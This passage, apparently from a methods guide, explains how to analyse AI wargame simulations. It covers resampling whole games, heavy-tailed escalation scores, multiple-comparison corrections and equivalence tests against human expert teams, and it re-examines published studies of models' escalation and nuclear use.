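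1. Draw ten games at random from the ten recorded ones. After each draw, put the game back, so that some games appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For every game drawn, keep all its players, turns and messages together.
3. Compute the quantity from this new set of games.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

When comparing two conditions, the analyst resamples games separately within each. If the harness ran the games in blocks that each contained every condition, the analyst should resample whole blocks instead.

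With few games this interval is somewhat too narrow. For ten games it is about 18 percent narrower than the one from the t distribution, so the example would give roughly 3.5 to 6.5. A permutation test avoids this problem when comparing two conditions. The analyst shuffles the condition labels among whole games and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Twenty games can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, and a computer can check them all.

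### Mixed models

A mixed model keeps every score and puts the links into the formula. For one nation on one day:

score = overall average + effect of the condition + effect of this game + effect of this nation in this game + remainder

The software estimates how much the game effects vary and widens the interval for the condition's effect accordingly. If every game has the same number of scores and only one condition, the result is practically the same as analysing one score per game. The extra work is worthwhile when games differ in length or when the question concerns players or turns.

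With ten games, the software has little data for estimating how much games vary, and its intervals are again too narrow without a small-sample correction. The usual version also assumes that the remainder follows a bell curve, which fits poorly when scores jump at a nuclear strike. Yes-or-no outcomes need a logistic version.

The links between players help when comparing them within a game. Rivera and colleagues noticed that Green, Pink and Yellow were rarely as violent as Blue, Orange, Purple and Red. To test whether Red is more violent than Green, an analyst can subtract Green's score from Red's in each of the ten games and study the differences. Anything that makes a whole game more violent raises both scores, so it largely cancels out. Comparing the two sets of ten scores as if they came from separate games would lose this advantage.

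### Ten games of eight nations: the 2024 study

The paper by Rivera and colleagues appeared in January 2024 and was the starting point for later experiments, including Elbaum and Panter's partial replication. It compared five models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each model played three scenarios ten times each, for 150 games in all. One scenario was neutral, one began just after Orange had invaded Purple, and one began after hackers apparently sponsored by Green had attacked Blue's military bases.

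Each day, each nation could take up to three of 27 actions and send any number of messages. The 14-day games produced 16,800 daily nation scores. The plots show the average score with a 95 percent bootstrap interval, and the paper reports no statistically significant de-escalation by any model in any scenario.

A bootstrap interval's meaning depends on whether the bootstrap drew games or nations. Rivera and colleagues drew games in both of their analyses. For each action, they totaled the number of times a model chose it in each game, divided by eight, the number of nations, and bootstrapped the resulting ten numbers. They also averaged state variables, such as military capacity, over each game's eight nations before bootstrapping.

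The paper is less clear about which unit it used for the escalation score itself. It describes the intervals as estimates of the mean "across these 10 simulations each with eight agents", which could refer to ten game averages or 80 nation scores. The score is defined as an average over the nations on each day, which suggests ten game averages. However, the paper says that the bootstrap for day-to-day changes in the score neglected correlations between actions. Still, the game was probably the unit for the main averages.

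Some conclusions depend on whether the ± figures come from whole games or from individual nation scores. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.78 ± 2.20 and Claude 2.0 scored 4.79 ± 1.63. If the ± figures come from whole games, the difference of about 5 points has an interval of roughly 2 to 8, and GPT-4 was more escalatory. If they come from 80 nation scores with a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −1 to 11, and the models can't be ranked. GPT-3.5, at 20.87 ± 2.91, scores clearly higher than Claude 2.0 either way. Rivera and colleagues published their simulation data and code, so another researcher could resample whole games to check which is the case.

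### When a few moves make up the average

The escalation score gives each type of action a weight, and the weights roughly double with each step up:

| Type of action | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Start formal peace negotiations | −2 |
| Status quo | Wait, or send a message | 0 |
| Posturing | Increase military capacities | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Impose trade restrictions | 12 |
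| Violent escalation | Full invasion | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Tactical nuclear strike | 60 |

The weights follow the formula 2^x − 4, with x running from 1 to 6. One nuclear strike therefore counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, and it takes 30 peaceful moves to cancel it. This reflects a common view among scholars of escalation that the step to nuclear weapons is much larger than the others. It also gives the scores a heavy tail, meaning a few extreme values can contribute much of the total.

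An average can hide such values. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base had almost the same average score. The table splits each average by type of action, using the published action counts, the weights and the 112 nation-days in a game.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Average escalation score | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Nuclear actions per game | 1.2 | 20.4 |
| Points from nuclear actions | 0.6 | 10.9 |
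| Points from violent, non-nuclear actions | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Points from non-violent escalation | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Points from posturing, minus de-escalation | 10.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons 17 times as often as GPT-3.5. Nuclear actions were 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's moves but 57 percent of its score. GPT-3.5 reached the same score mostly through arms purchases, alliances and military exercises. The two models would look equally dangerous from the averages alone.

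The choice of weights can change or even reverse a comparison. Suppose one game contains 30 acts of non-violent escalation and another contains six nuclear strikes. Both score 360 points on the scale above. On a scale that rises in equal steps, with 2 points for non-violent escalation and 4 for a nuclear strike, the first scores 60 and the second 24. Rivera and colleagues also calculated their results with two other scales, a sensible check for any study that combines different moves into one score.

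Heavy tails also affect the intervals. Suppose nine of ten games average 4.8 points per nation per day, and in the tenth, each of the eight nations also launches two nuclear strikes. That game's average rises to 13.4 and the overall average to 5.7, while the median stays at 4.8. About 35 percent of bootstrap samples would leave out the extreme game, so the interval would depend heavily on how often that game happened to be drawn. Excluding it as an outlier would remove the most important result.

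The figures for nuclear actions as a share of all actions have related problems. Llama 2 Chat's share was 0.20 ± 0.24 percent, an interval that includes impossible negative values. GPT-3.5's share was almost identical, at 0.21 percent, although it took three times as many nuclear actions per game. The shares were close because GPT-3.5 also took more actions in total, about 580 per game compared with roughly 240 for Llama 2 Chat, counting messages as actions.

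GPT-4's published share of nuclear actions is 0.00 ± 0.00 percent. The bootstrap typically gives zero uncertainty for events that never occurred in the sample, but the exact upper limit for ten games without a nuclear strike is 26 percent. The share of games with at least one nuclear strike, with its own interval, is easier to interpret than the average score or the share of actions. A plot of every game shows what that share leaves out, and Rivera and colleagues included one for the daily scores.

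### Counting strikes by the game

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the same code to study which targets models attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, ten in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each game, one model ran all six nations for 14 turns, with up to three actions per nation per turn. A game can therefore contain up to 252 actions, and the 90 games up to 22,680.

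The measure of legal risk counts the strikes on purely civilian targets in each game and averages the counts over the games, so its sample is made up of games rather than individual actions. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per game and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Strikes in one game are often replies to each other, so the roughly 104 strikes by Llama 3.1 aren't 104 separate decisions to attack civilians.

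An average of 0.90 means 27 strikes in 30 games, but those strikes could be spread over 27 games or concentrated in three. Drinkall therefore also gives breach rates, which range from 16.7 to 66.7 percent across the models. If these are shares of each model's 30 games, the lowest is 5 games and the highest is 20, with Wilson intervals of about 7 to 34 percent and 49 to 81 percent. The intervals don't overlap, so the models with the lowest and highest rates almost certainly differ in this game. Comparisons between regions are much weaker because each model played only ten games per region.

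The second set of measures also has a heavy tail. Each type of civilian or dual-use target is assigned an estimated number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, so one strike on a city counts as much as 44 strikes on bridges. Each estimate is the average of three historical cases, and Drinkall warns that outliers affect the estimates and recommends using them only to compare models.

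Expected harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of that rise should treat each game's difference between late and early turns as one observation. It also needs a rule for games in which one period has no strikes on protected targets, because that period has no average per strike.

### 108,120 actions in the Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, May 2026) raises the same question on a much larger scale. Adl and Williams simulated American pressure to acquire Greenland from Denmark. In each game, six of eight recent models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada, and each model chose one of eight actions in each of five rounds. Each game therefore produced 30 actions, and the 3,604 games produced 108,120.

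The main statistical tests treat the 77,137 actions from 2,572 English-language games as independent observations. In one test, models chose escalatory actions 16.1 percent of the time in the version where Russia acts as a spoiler and 22.2 percent in the version where it doesn't, with a p-value of about 10^−100.

In the worst case, all 30 actions in each game would be copies of one another, leaving 2,572 independent observations, split evenly between the versions. The difference would still be about four standard errors from zero, with a p-value near 0.0001. The effect in these games is probably real, but the published p-value greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence. In another test, escalatory actions rose from 10.7 percent under a neutral baseline to 28.6 percent under prompts that presented American acquisition as a real possibility. That difference would be about eight standard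 errors from zero in the same worst case.

The third comparison is not statistically significant when the model is the unit of analysis. Adl and Williams report that the three models of Chinese origin behave differently from the five Western ones, with a p-value of about 10^−259. A claim about Chinese and Western models in general compares two groups of models, so each model should count as one observation. The escalation rates listed in the paper average 32 percent for the Chinese group and 24 percent for the Western group, and a t-test on the eight rates gives a p-value of about 0.13. More games would measure the differences between these eight models more precisely but would not provide more evidence about Chinese models in general.

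Adl and Williams also fitted a formula with five weights to each model's choices, including weights for the model's own gain and for breaking norms. They bootstrapped the weights 200 times per model, resampling individual actions. Each game contains five linked choices by the model, so GPT-5.4's 10,575 actions come from 2,115 games. If the correlation between those choices were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. An appendix gives separate intervals for each combination of model and role but doesn't state the resampling unit. The smallest combination has 1,613 actions, from about 323 games. Another appendix mentions standard errors clustered by random seed, but the main tables don't use them.

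A robustness check by Adl and Williams suggests that their intervals are too narrow. When a call to a model failed, the program entered a cooperative offer in its place. They dropped the 524 games in which this had happened and refitted the weights. Only 13 of the 40 new intervals overlapped the old ones, although about 85 percent of the games were the same. Removing the false offers changes the estimates systematically, which explains part of the shift, but the original intervals were still misleading for most of the weights.

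They also tested the method on simulated data and found that all the intervals contained the true value. But the simulated choices came from the same formula that the analysis assumes, so the test couldn't reveal links the formula leaves out. A better test would simulate whole games in which players react to each other, then count how often the intervals contain the true value.

Even games aren't always separate observations. By the paper's own classification, 317 of the 2,572 English games have records that look as if a stand-in program had answered instead of a model, with replies after about 2 milliseconds. None of the 1,043 Danish and Chinese games has records that clearly came from real models. Adl and Williams therefore treat the language comparisons as exploratory, but the problem also affects their headline result that the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 58 of 3,080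 games. Forty-nine of the 58 were in Danish or Chinese, and the other nine were among 2,037 English games, a rate of 0.4 percent. In 32 of the 58, DeepSeek V3.2 made the same five moves in the same order. A very consistent model might do this, and a stand-in program would do it easily.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A study that compares several models, scenarios and prompts needs a stricter significance threshold for each test. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, dividing 5 percent by the number of tests left, including the current one. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false finding at 5 percent or less, whether or not the tests are linked.

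The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share among all the findings to 5 percent. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. For five invented p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
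| 0.001 | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| 0.011 | – | Finding | Finding |
| 0.020 | – | – | Finding |
| 0.041 | – | – | – |
| 0.300 | – | – | – |

Holm's method suits claims that people may act on, such as a claim that a prompt prevents nuclear use. The Benjamini-Hochberg method suits a search through many prompts for a few worth testing again. A plan with one main outcome and one main comparison needs no correction for that test.

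Rivera and colleagues tested seven changes to their prompt on three models, for a total of 21 comparisons with the original prompt. The changes included banning messages, removing the nations' goals, and telling the models that the game was only a simulation. None significantly changed the average escalation score, which the researchers took as a sign of some robustness. But with ten games per version, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least about 6 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.3 for Claude 2.0. Claude's average was 4.8, so the experiment could easily have missed a prompt change that halved its score.

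Another 21 comparisons tested the share of violent and nuclear actions, and removing the goals significantly reduced GPT-3.5's share. If no prompt had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result in 21 independent tests would be about 66 percent. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0024. The result is weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason to run the experiment that League and Dawson proposed two years later, when they came to suspect goals as the cause of escalation in a different game.

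Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix an analysis that treats linked turns or players as independent. Adl and Williams applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to their four main tests, and it raised the p-value for the comparison of Chinese and Western models from 6 × 10^−259 to 8 × 10^−259. Analysts should reduce the data to independent units before applying a correction.

### A minimum reporting table

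Most of the uncertainties above would disappear if each study reported a few basic facts. The examples come from the three studies.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of games, players, turns and actions, each given separately | 2,572 English games, 77,137 actions (Adl and Williams) |
| Games excluded or repaired, and the reason | 524 games with moves inserted after failed calls (Adl and Williams) |
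| The single result that each game contributes | Number of strikes on civilian targets (Drinkall) |
| Average with its interval, the method and the unit resampled | 20.87 ± 2.91 from ten games, unit unclear (Rivera and colleagues) |
| Every game's result, or at least the median and range | Ten separate lines for each model (Rivera and colleagues) |
| Share of games with each rare event, with an exact interval | 0 of 10 for GPT-4, so at most 26 percent (Rivera and colleagues) |
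| Anything that links separate games, such as shared seeds | 20 random seeds reused across conditions (Adl and Williams) |
| Number of comparisons made, and the correction used | Four tests, Benjamini-Hochberg (Adl and Williams) |
| A public data file from which readers can rebuild each game | Simulation data and code online (Rivera and colleagues) |

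## Comparing many model runs with few human teams

An experimenter comparing two models can easily add games for both, but in a comparison with people, only the model's games are easy to add. As these accumulate, uncertainty about the human players soon makes up nearly all the uncertainty in the result.

### How the human sample limits precision

Even with 48 expert teams, the Taiwan Strait study by Lamparth and colleagues had the problem of fewer human teams than model runs. For each set-up, ten simulated teams of six played each of the eight versions of the game, giving 80 games. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have since been superseded, did not differ significantly from the experts in how often they chose 16, 10 and 9 of the 21 actions, respectively.

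For an action that about half the teams choose, the smallest difference that such a comparison can detect with 80 percent power is roughly:

difference = 2.8 × √(0.25/H + 0.25/M)

H is the number of human teams, M is the number of model games, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier power formulas. With 48 teams and 80 games, the result is 26 percentage points. With unlimited model games, the second term disappears, but the result is still 20 points.

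| Model games | 48 human teams | 96 human teams | 196 human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 26 points | 21 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 21 points | 15 points | 11 points |
| Unlimited | 20 points | 14 points | 10 points |

Going from 80 to 1,000 model games helps about as much as doubling the number of expert teams, but running more than 1,000 adds almost nothing. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes 196 teams, or nearly 900 experts at the study's average team size, no matter how many games the model plays.

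The published intervals show the same imbalance. Lamparth and colleagues calculated how often a team acted aggressively in the second move after a de-escalatory first move. The rate was 65 percent for the human teams (interval 50 to 78), 73 percent for GPT-4 (63 to 83) and 86 percent for GPT-4o (78 to 94). They describe GPT-4 as closer to the experts than the other two models, which is probably right, but the interval for the experts' own rate is 28 points wide.

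### Weak evidence of likeness

If a study counts an action as a match whenever a test finds no significant difference, a match may only mean that the sample was too small. Suppose 24 of the 48 expert teams choose a cyber operation, and a model chooses it in 50 of 80 games. The rates are 50 and 62.5 percent, the p-value is 0.17, and the action counts as a match. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 30 percentage points, so the model could be choosing cyber operations far more often than the experts. If the true rates were 50 and 65 percent, a study of this size would report a match about 61 percent of the time.

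The number of matches also depends on the size of the study. Nearly every action would have matched with ten expert teams, and very few would have with a thousand. The figure of 16 out of 21 therefore does not measure how closely GPT-3.5 resembled the experts. Comparing it with GPT-4o's 9 is fairer, because both models were compared with the same experts and played the same number of games.

The differences between GPT-4o and the experts are better evidence than the matches. A model identical to the experts would differ significantly on about one of the 21 actions by chance, but GPT-4o differed significantly on 12.

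The same caution applies to the study's experimental treatments. Neither the accuracy of the AI weapon nor the crew's training had a significant effect on the experts, or on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Lamparth and colleagues take this as a sign that models could generally simulate human behavior in wargames. But if the teams were split evenly, each test compared 24 human teams with 24 others, and a sample that small can reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more. The experts may well have cared about the weapon's accuracy without the study detecting it.

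Later papers can also overstate a comparison like this one. Payne summarizes it as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the study reports that models *can* be more aggressive, and its results are mixed. All the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. When the models wrote out a team discussion before choosing, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts' aggressiveness score, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. That score counts gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, and the researchers acknowledge that their classification is subjective.

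### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst chooses a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. To show equivalence, two one-sided tests must both reject this assumption, one for a model that chooses the action too often and one for a model that chooses it too rarely. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) credits the procedure to Schuirmann (1987).

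The analyst computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and checks whether it lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5 percent error. For example, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which had people rate recordings on a five-point scale, set a margin of 0.25 points. The interval for the difference between its two models ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so it counted them as equivalent.

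The invented results below use a margin of 20 points for an action that half the expert teams choose.

| Expert teams | Model games | Ordinary test at 5 percent | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 20 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 48 | 40 of 80 | No significant difference | −15 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 of 48 | 50 of 80 | No significant difference | −2 to 27 | Not shown |
| 24 of 48 | 64 of 80 | Significant difference | 16 to 44 | Not shown |
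| 240 of 480 | 450 of 800 | Significant difference | 2 to 11 | Yes |

The ordinary test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the first row supports a claim that the model and the experts are similar. In the last row, the model does differ from the experts, but by too little to matter under this margin.

A margin of 20 points is generous. With a margin of 10, even the first row doesn't show equivalence, although the two rates are identical. Unlimited model games would narrow its interval only to about 12 points either side of zero, so 48 teams can't show equivalence within 10 points for such an action. If the model's true rate matched the experts', a study with unlimited model games would need about 214 expert teams for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence at that margin. The actual study had 214 individual experts, not 214 teams.

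*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether shrinking a model changes its answers, states in its registration that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". A wargame plan could include the same sentence, and it should also set the equivalence margin, which takes some judgment. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 points because the gaps between its better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points, then repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares a model with human annotators, sets the margin as a fraction of the usual disagreement between people.

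A wargame designer could base the margin on the difference between teams of officers and teams of diplomats, since few people would object to a model that differs from either group by less than the groups differ from each other. The margin should also depend on the action. A difference of ten percentage points may be unimportant for a choice that half the teams make, but if expert teams open fire in 5 percent of games and a model does so in 15 percent, the model opens fire three times as often.

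A plan that tests 21 actions also needs a rule for combining the results. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* used 24 criteria and called two sets of exam questions strictly similar if they were equivalent on all 24 and practically similar if they were equivalent on at least 19. In a wargame, a rule like this should not let matches on 20 minor actions hide a difference on opening fire.

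Some studies of AI systems use a non-inferiority test instead, which checks only whether the model is no worse than people. In the simulations in *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model better than the human raters passed the non-inferiority test 98 percent of the time and the equivalence test 3 percent of the time. The equivalence test suits a wargame like the Taiwan Strait game, whose designers deliberately gave it no best answer, because a non-inferiority test would first need agreement on what counts as playing well.

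### Which spread to compare

Human teams and model runs can have the same average but vary for different reasons. Expert teams differ because their members have different careers, temperaments and beliefs about China, while runs of one model under one prompt are more like one respondent answering the same question repeatedly.

Suppose that experts and a model both choose a cyber operation half the time. Half the experts might choose it in nearly any replay and the other half almost never, while the model might have an even chance of choosing it on every run. If each team makes this yes-or-no choice once, the variance is 0.25 in both cases, so the data look the same. A survey researcher can distinguish the two cases by asking the same people again. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 people repeated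 their answers two weeks later, to learn how consistent each person was before judging a model's imitation of them. A wargame team can't be retested this way because it would remember its first game.

Several studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed found less variation in models' answers than in people's. This distorts any result expressed relative to the spread. Suppose a more hostile China raises an aggressiveness score by half a point among both experts and models, but single games have a standard deviation of 1.0 for experts and 0.4 for models. The standardized effect (the difference divided by the standard deviation) would be 0.5 for experts and 1.25 for models, so the same change in behavior would look two and a half times as large in the models. Detecting it would take about 63 expert teams per version, compared with about 10 model games.

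An experimenter could raise the temperature until the model's spread matched the experts'. That would also change the model's average behavior, as it did in Elbaum and Panter's games, and the added variation would be unrelated to why experts disagree.

The right comparison depends on the claim. To test whether a model's typical choice differs from that of expert teams, an analyst needs the variance between runs and the variance between teams, both of which are in the formula above. To claim that the model can stand in for a population of experts, the analyst must also show that it reproduces the disagreements among them.

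### Simulated backgrounds

The main argument that a model can stand in for many different people is that its training text contains many people's views, and that describing a person in the prompt selects the matching views. Argyle and colleagues (2023), as summarized in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), gave GPT-3 the real backgrounds of respondents to an American election survey. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94. If this worked for wargames, a hundred runs with a hundred invented officials would be much more like asking a hundred people than asking one person a hundred times.

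Lamparth and colleagues gave their simulated players backgrounds taken from the experts' survey answers. Changing the mix of backgrounds made no significant difference to any action in any of the three models. They then described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and again found no significant difference.

These are also null results, and comparing 80 games with 80 can miss a difference of up to about 22 percentage points. But one would expect pacifists and sociopaths to differ by far more than that on whether to open fire, so this null result is informative. The written discussions are consistent with this result. Each simulated player usually spoke once, briefly, and agreed with the others, even when the prompt told the players to disagree.

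The result applies to three old models and to a design in which one model wrote the whole team's discussion. A current model might do better, especially if a separate copy played each official. The researchers suggest that future models will probably hold better discussions, and that training a separate model for each player might help it reflect that player's background, though this would take a lot of computing.

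Giving players backgrounds can also produce stereotypes. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which a model given a social identity answered more like outsiders' idea of that group than like its members. A simulated admiral may resemble the public's idea of an admiral. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) notes that few studies isolate the effect of the persona description, even in survey research.

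A designer can test this directly by having each of ten simulated teams play one version of the game 20 times. If the backgrounds have no effect and the true rate is 50 percent, the ten teams' rates will have a standard deviation of about 11 points through chance alone. If half the teams have a true rate of 10 percent and the other half 90 percent, the standard deviation will be above 40 points. Lamparth and colleagues used the same ten teams in every version and set-up. This keeps comparisons between set-ups fair, but it can't show how much the teams differ because each team played each version only once.

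### How many people a model can replace

More simulated answers can make a wrong result look more certain. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) offers a way to measure this problem. In the paper's illustration, 40 percent of people would answer yes, but 60 percent of a model's answers are yes. With few simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide and usually includes 40 percent. From about 18 answers on, it is too narrow to include 40 percent.

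Their method starts with many questions that real people have already answered. For each question, it builds intervals from increasing numbers of simulated answers. It then finds the largest number at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all the questions. That number, corrected for the deliberate widening of the intervals, is how many real respondents the model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 on American opinion questions, the highest of eight models. On school mathematics questions, all eight were worth around 20 or fewer.

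Nobody can yet calculate this number for wargames. Huang and colleagues used 385 opinion questions with at least 400 human answers each, while the Taiwan Strait study has 48 teams and 21 linked actions in one crisis. The figures for opinion questions may not apply to wargames either, because they differed so much between two kinds of survey.

### Newer comparisons

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, against human players in four simulations. These covered the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China rivalry over Taiwan, and an American wildfire. The human players were MBA students, not security experts. Each country or organization had one group playing it, which chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from three to six options each.

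The main measure was how often a model chose the same action as the students. In the first round, with 63 decisions, agreement ranged from 25 percent for Grok to 54 percent for Gemini. In the second round, with 45 decisions, it fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the second-round results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

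Solopova and colleagues attribute the fall to growing complexity as the crises develop, but a difference in set-up could also explain it. The students made their second-round choices after the class had announced and discussed the first-round results. The models apparently made theirs without seeing those results, because the published prompt called for both rounds in a single reply.

The 22 actors listed would give 66 decisions in the first round and 48 in the second, so the totals of 63 and 45 seem to leave out one actor's choices. Claude's scores of 0.533 and 0.262 don't correspond to any whole number of matches out of those totals, though 32 of 60 and 11 of 42 would fit.

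The larger problem is that there is only one student group per actor and no repeated model runs. Without a second group, we don't know how often two student groups would agree. Suppose student groups choose among four options with probabilities of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent. Two groups would then agree only 36 percent of the time. A model that chose with the same probabilities would also match a student group 36 percent of the time, while a model that always picked the most popular option would match 50 percent of the time. The measure therefore favors models that vary less than the people they are meant to stand in for.

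*RuleSmith* (2026), a study of automated game balancing, has people play a strategy game against two small models. People won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger. The totals imply only three human players, all of them authors of the paper, who each played 20 games against each model. The published intervals assume that every game is independent, which the paper calls a working assumption. Sixty games by three people are much weaker evidence about human players in general than about those three.

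Other researchers avoid the shortage of expert teams by using different human evidence. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses repeated rock-paper-scissors, which psychologists and economists have long studied with human players, so the comparison is firmer but the decisions are much simpler. Adl and Williams compare their models' actions in the Greenland game with a database of real territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those decisions had real consequences, but someone has to translate each historical event into one of eight game actions, and the most famous crises are probably in the models' training data.

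### Making better use of few teams

With a limited number of expert teams, an experimenter can use model runs to sharpen the human estimate without treating them as people. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. The model predicts what each real team will do, and the analyst measures how far the predictions miss. The estimate is then:

human rate = model's average over many simulated teams + average of (real choice − prediction) over the real teams

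The second term corrects the model's bias if the real teams are a fair sample of the population of interest. The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between the predictions and the real choices. With unlimited model runs and the best weighting of the two terms, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r², so 48 teams give the precision of 64 if r is 0.5 and of 50 if r is 0.2. A model that ignores players' backgrounds can predict differences between versions of the game but not between teams playing the same version, so the gain in the Taiwan Strait game would probably have been small.

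Models can also help choose which game the experts should play. A designer might run 20 versions with models, fix the confusing instructions and have the scarce expert teams test the two most promising versions. The selection would still be imperfect. Cui and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, compared models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Some of those human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but a designer who trusted the models would often use expert teams to test effects that people don't show.

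Lamparth and colleagues published the full briefing, options and results of the Taiwan Strait game, so newer models may have been trained on them. If someone repeats the game with a newer model, the model's agreement with the experts could partly reflect memorization. A clean test needs a new scenario and new expert teams to play it.

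## Checking a published result: 21 simulated nuclear crises

Payne's tournament of simulated nuclear crises made headlines in February 2026, mainly because tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95 percent of the games. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Readers can check many of its numbers by hand using the appendix and the code and results that Payne put online.

### How the games worked

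Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a much larger army. The briefing described Alpha's leader as cautious and image-conscious, and Beta's as unpredictable and cunning.

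On every turn, after the reflection and forecast, each model chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models never saw. Nuclear signaling was 125, limited nuclear use 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game.

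The tournament used seven scenarios. Nine games, each of up to 40 turns, used the three scenarios without deadlines: a test of alliance leadership and two versions of a contest between a rising and a declining power. The other 12 games used the four scenarios with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns: a race for minerals, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime's survival and a standoff over territory.

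Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels of the menu, numbered 125 or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of a simulated accident, in which the program raised the action by one to three steps. The chance was higher when the model rated the risk of miscalculation higher. Only the affected model was told that the change was an accident. At 10 percent, a side that spends ten turns at nuclear levels has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

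### Looking for a repeated condition

Estimating run-to-run variance requires at least two games with the same models on the same sides of the same scenario. Payne's paper doesn't list the games, but a reader can work out part of the list from the tables. Gemini and GPT-5.2 played each other in five games with deadlines, and only four scenarios had deadlines, so they must have played at least one scenario twice.

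GPT-5.2 won one game and lost one in each of the first-strike and regime-survival scenarios. Both losses must have been to Gemini, because GPT-5.2 beat Claude in all three of their games with deadlines. Payne also describes Gemini as the loser in both of GPT-5.2's wins. GPT-5.2 and Gemini therefore seem to have played each scenario twice, winning one game each.

These games were true repeats only if the models kept the same sides, because Alpha and Beta had different forces and briefings. Payne writes that every model played both sides during the tournament, but the paper doesn't give the sides for each game. If the models swapped sides, that could explain why the winner changed. If they didn't, the same condition produced different winners on both occasions, which would mean that chance has a large influence on who wins. The published results files should show which side each model played.

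Even true repeats would reveal little, because each condition would have only two runs. If one of two runs ends in a win, the exact 95 percent interval for the win rate is about 1 to 99 percent. The study can't measure how much results vary within a single condition, and all its percentages are averages over different opponents, scenarios and sides.

### What the 95 percent counts

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. If the games were independent draws from one pool, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would be 76 to 99.9 percent. But Payne chose the pairings and scenarios, so the interval is only a rough guide to what a second tournament with the same mix of games might produce.

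The rates for individual models are lower than the 95 percent of games in which at least one side crossed the threshold. Claude crossed it in 12 of its 14 results (86 percent), Gemini in 11 (79 percent) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64 percent). Each model has 14 results from 13 games because its game against itself counts once for each side. Together, the three models crossed the threshold in 32 of 42 results, or 76 percent.

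In the paper, 95 percent is also the share of games with nuclear signaling by both sides, and 76 percent is also the share in which at least one side threatened a strategic strike.

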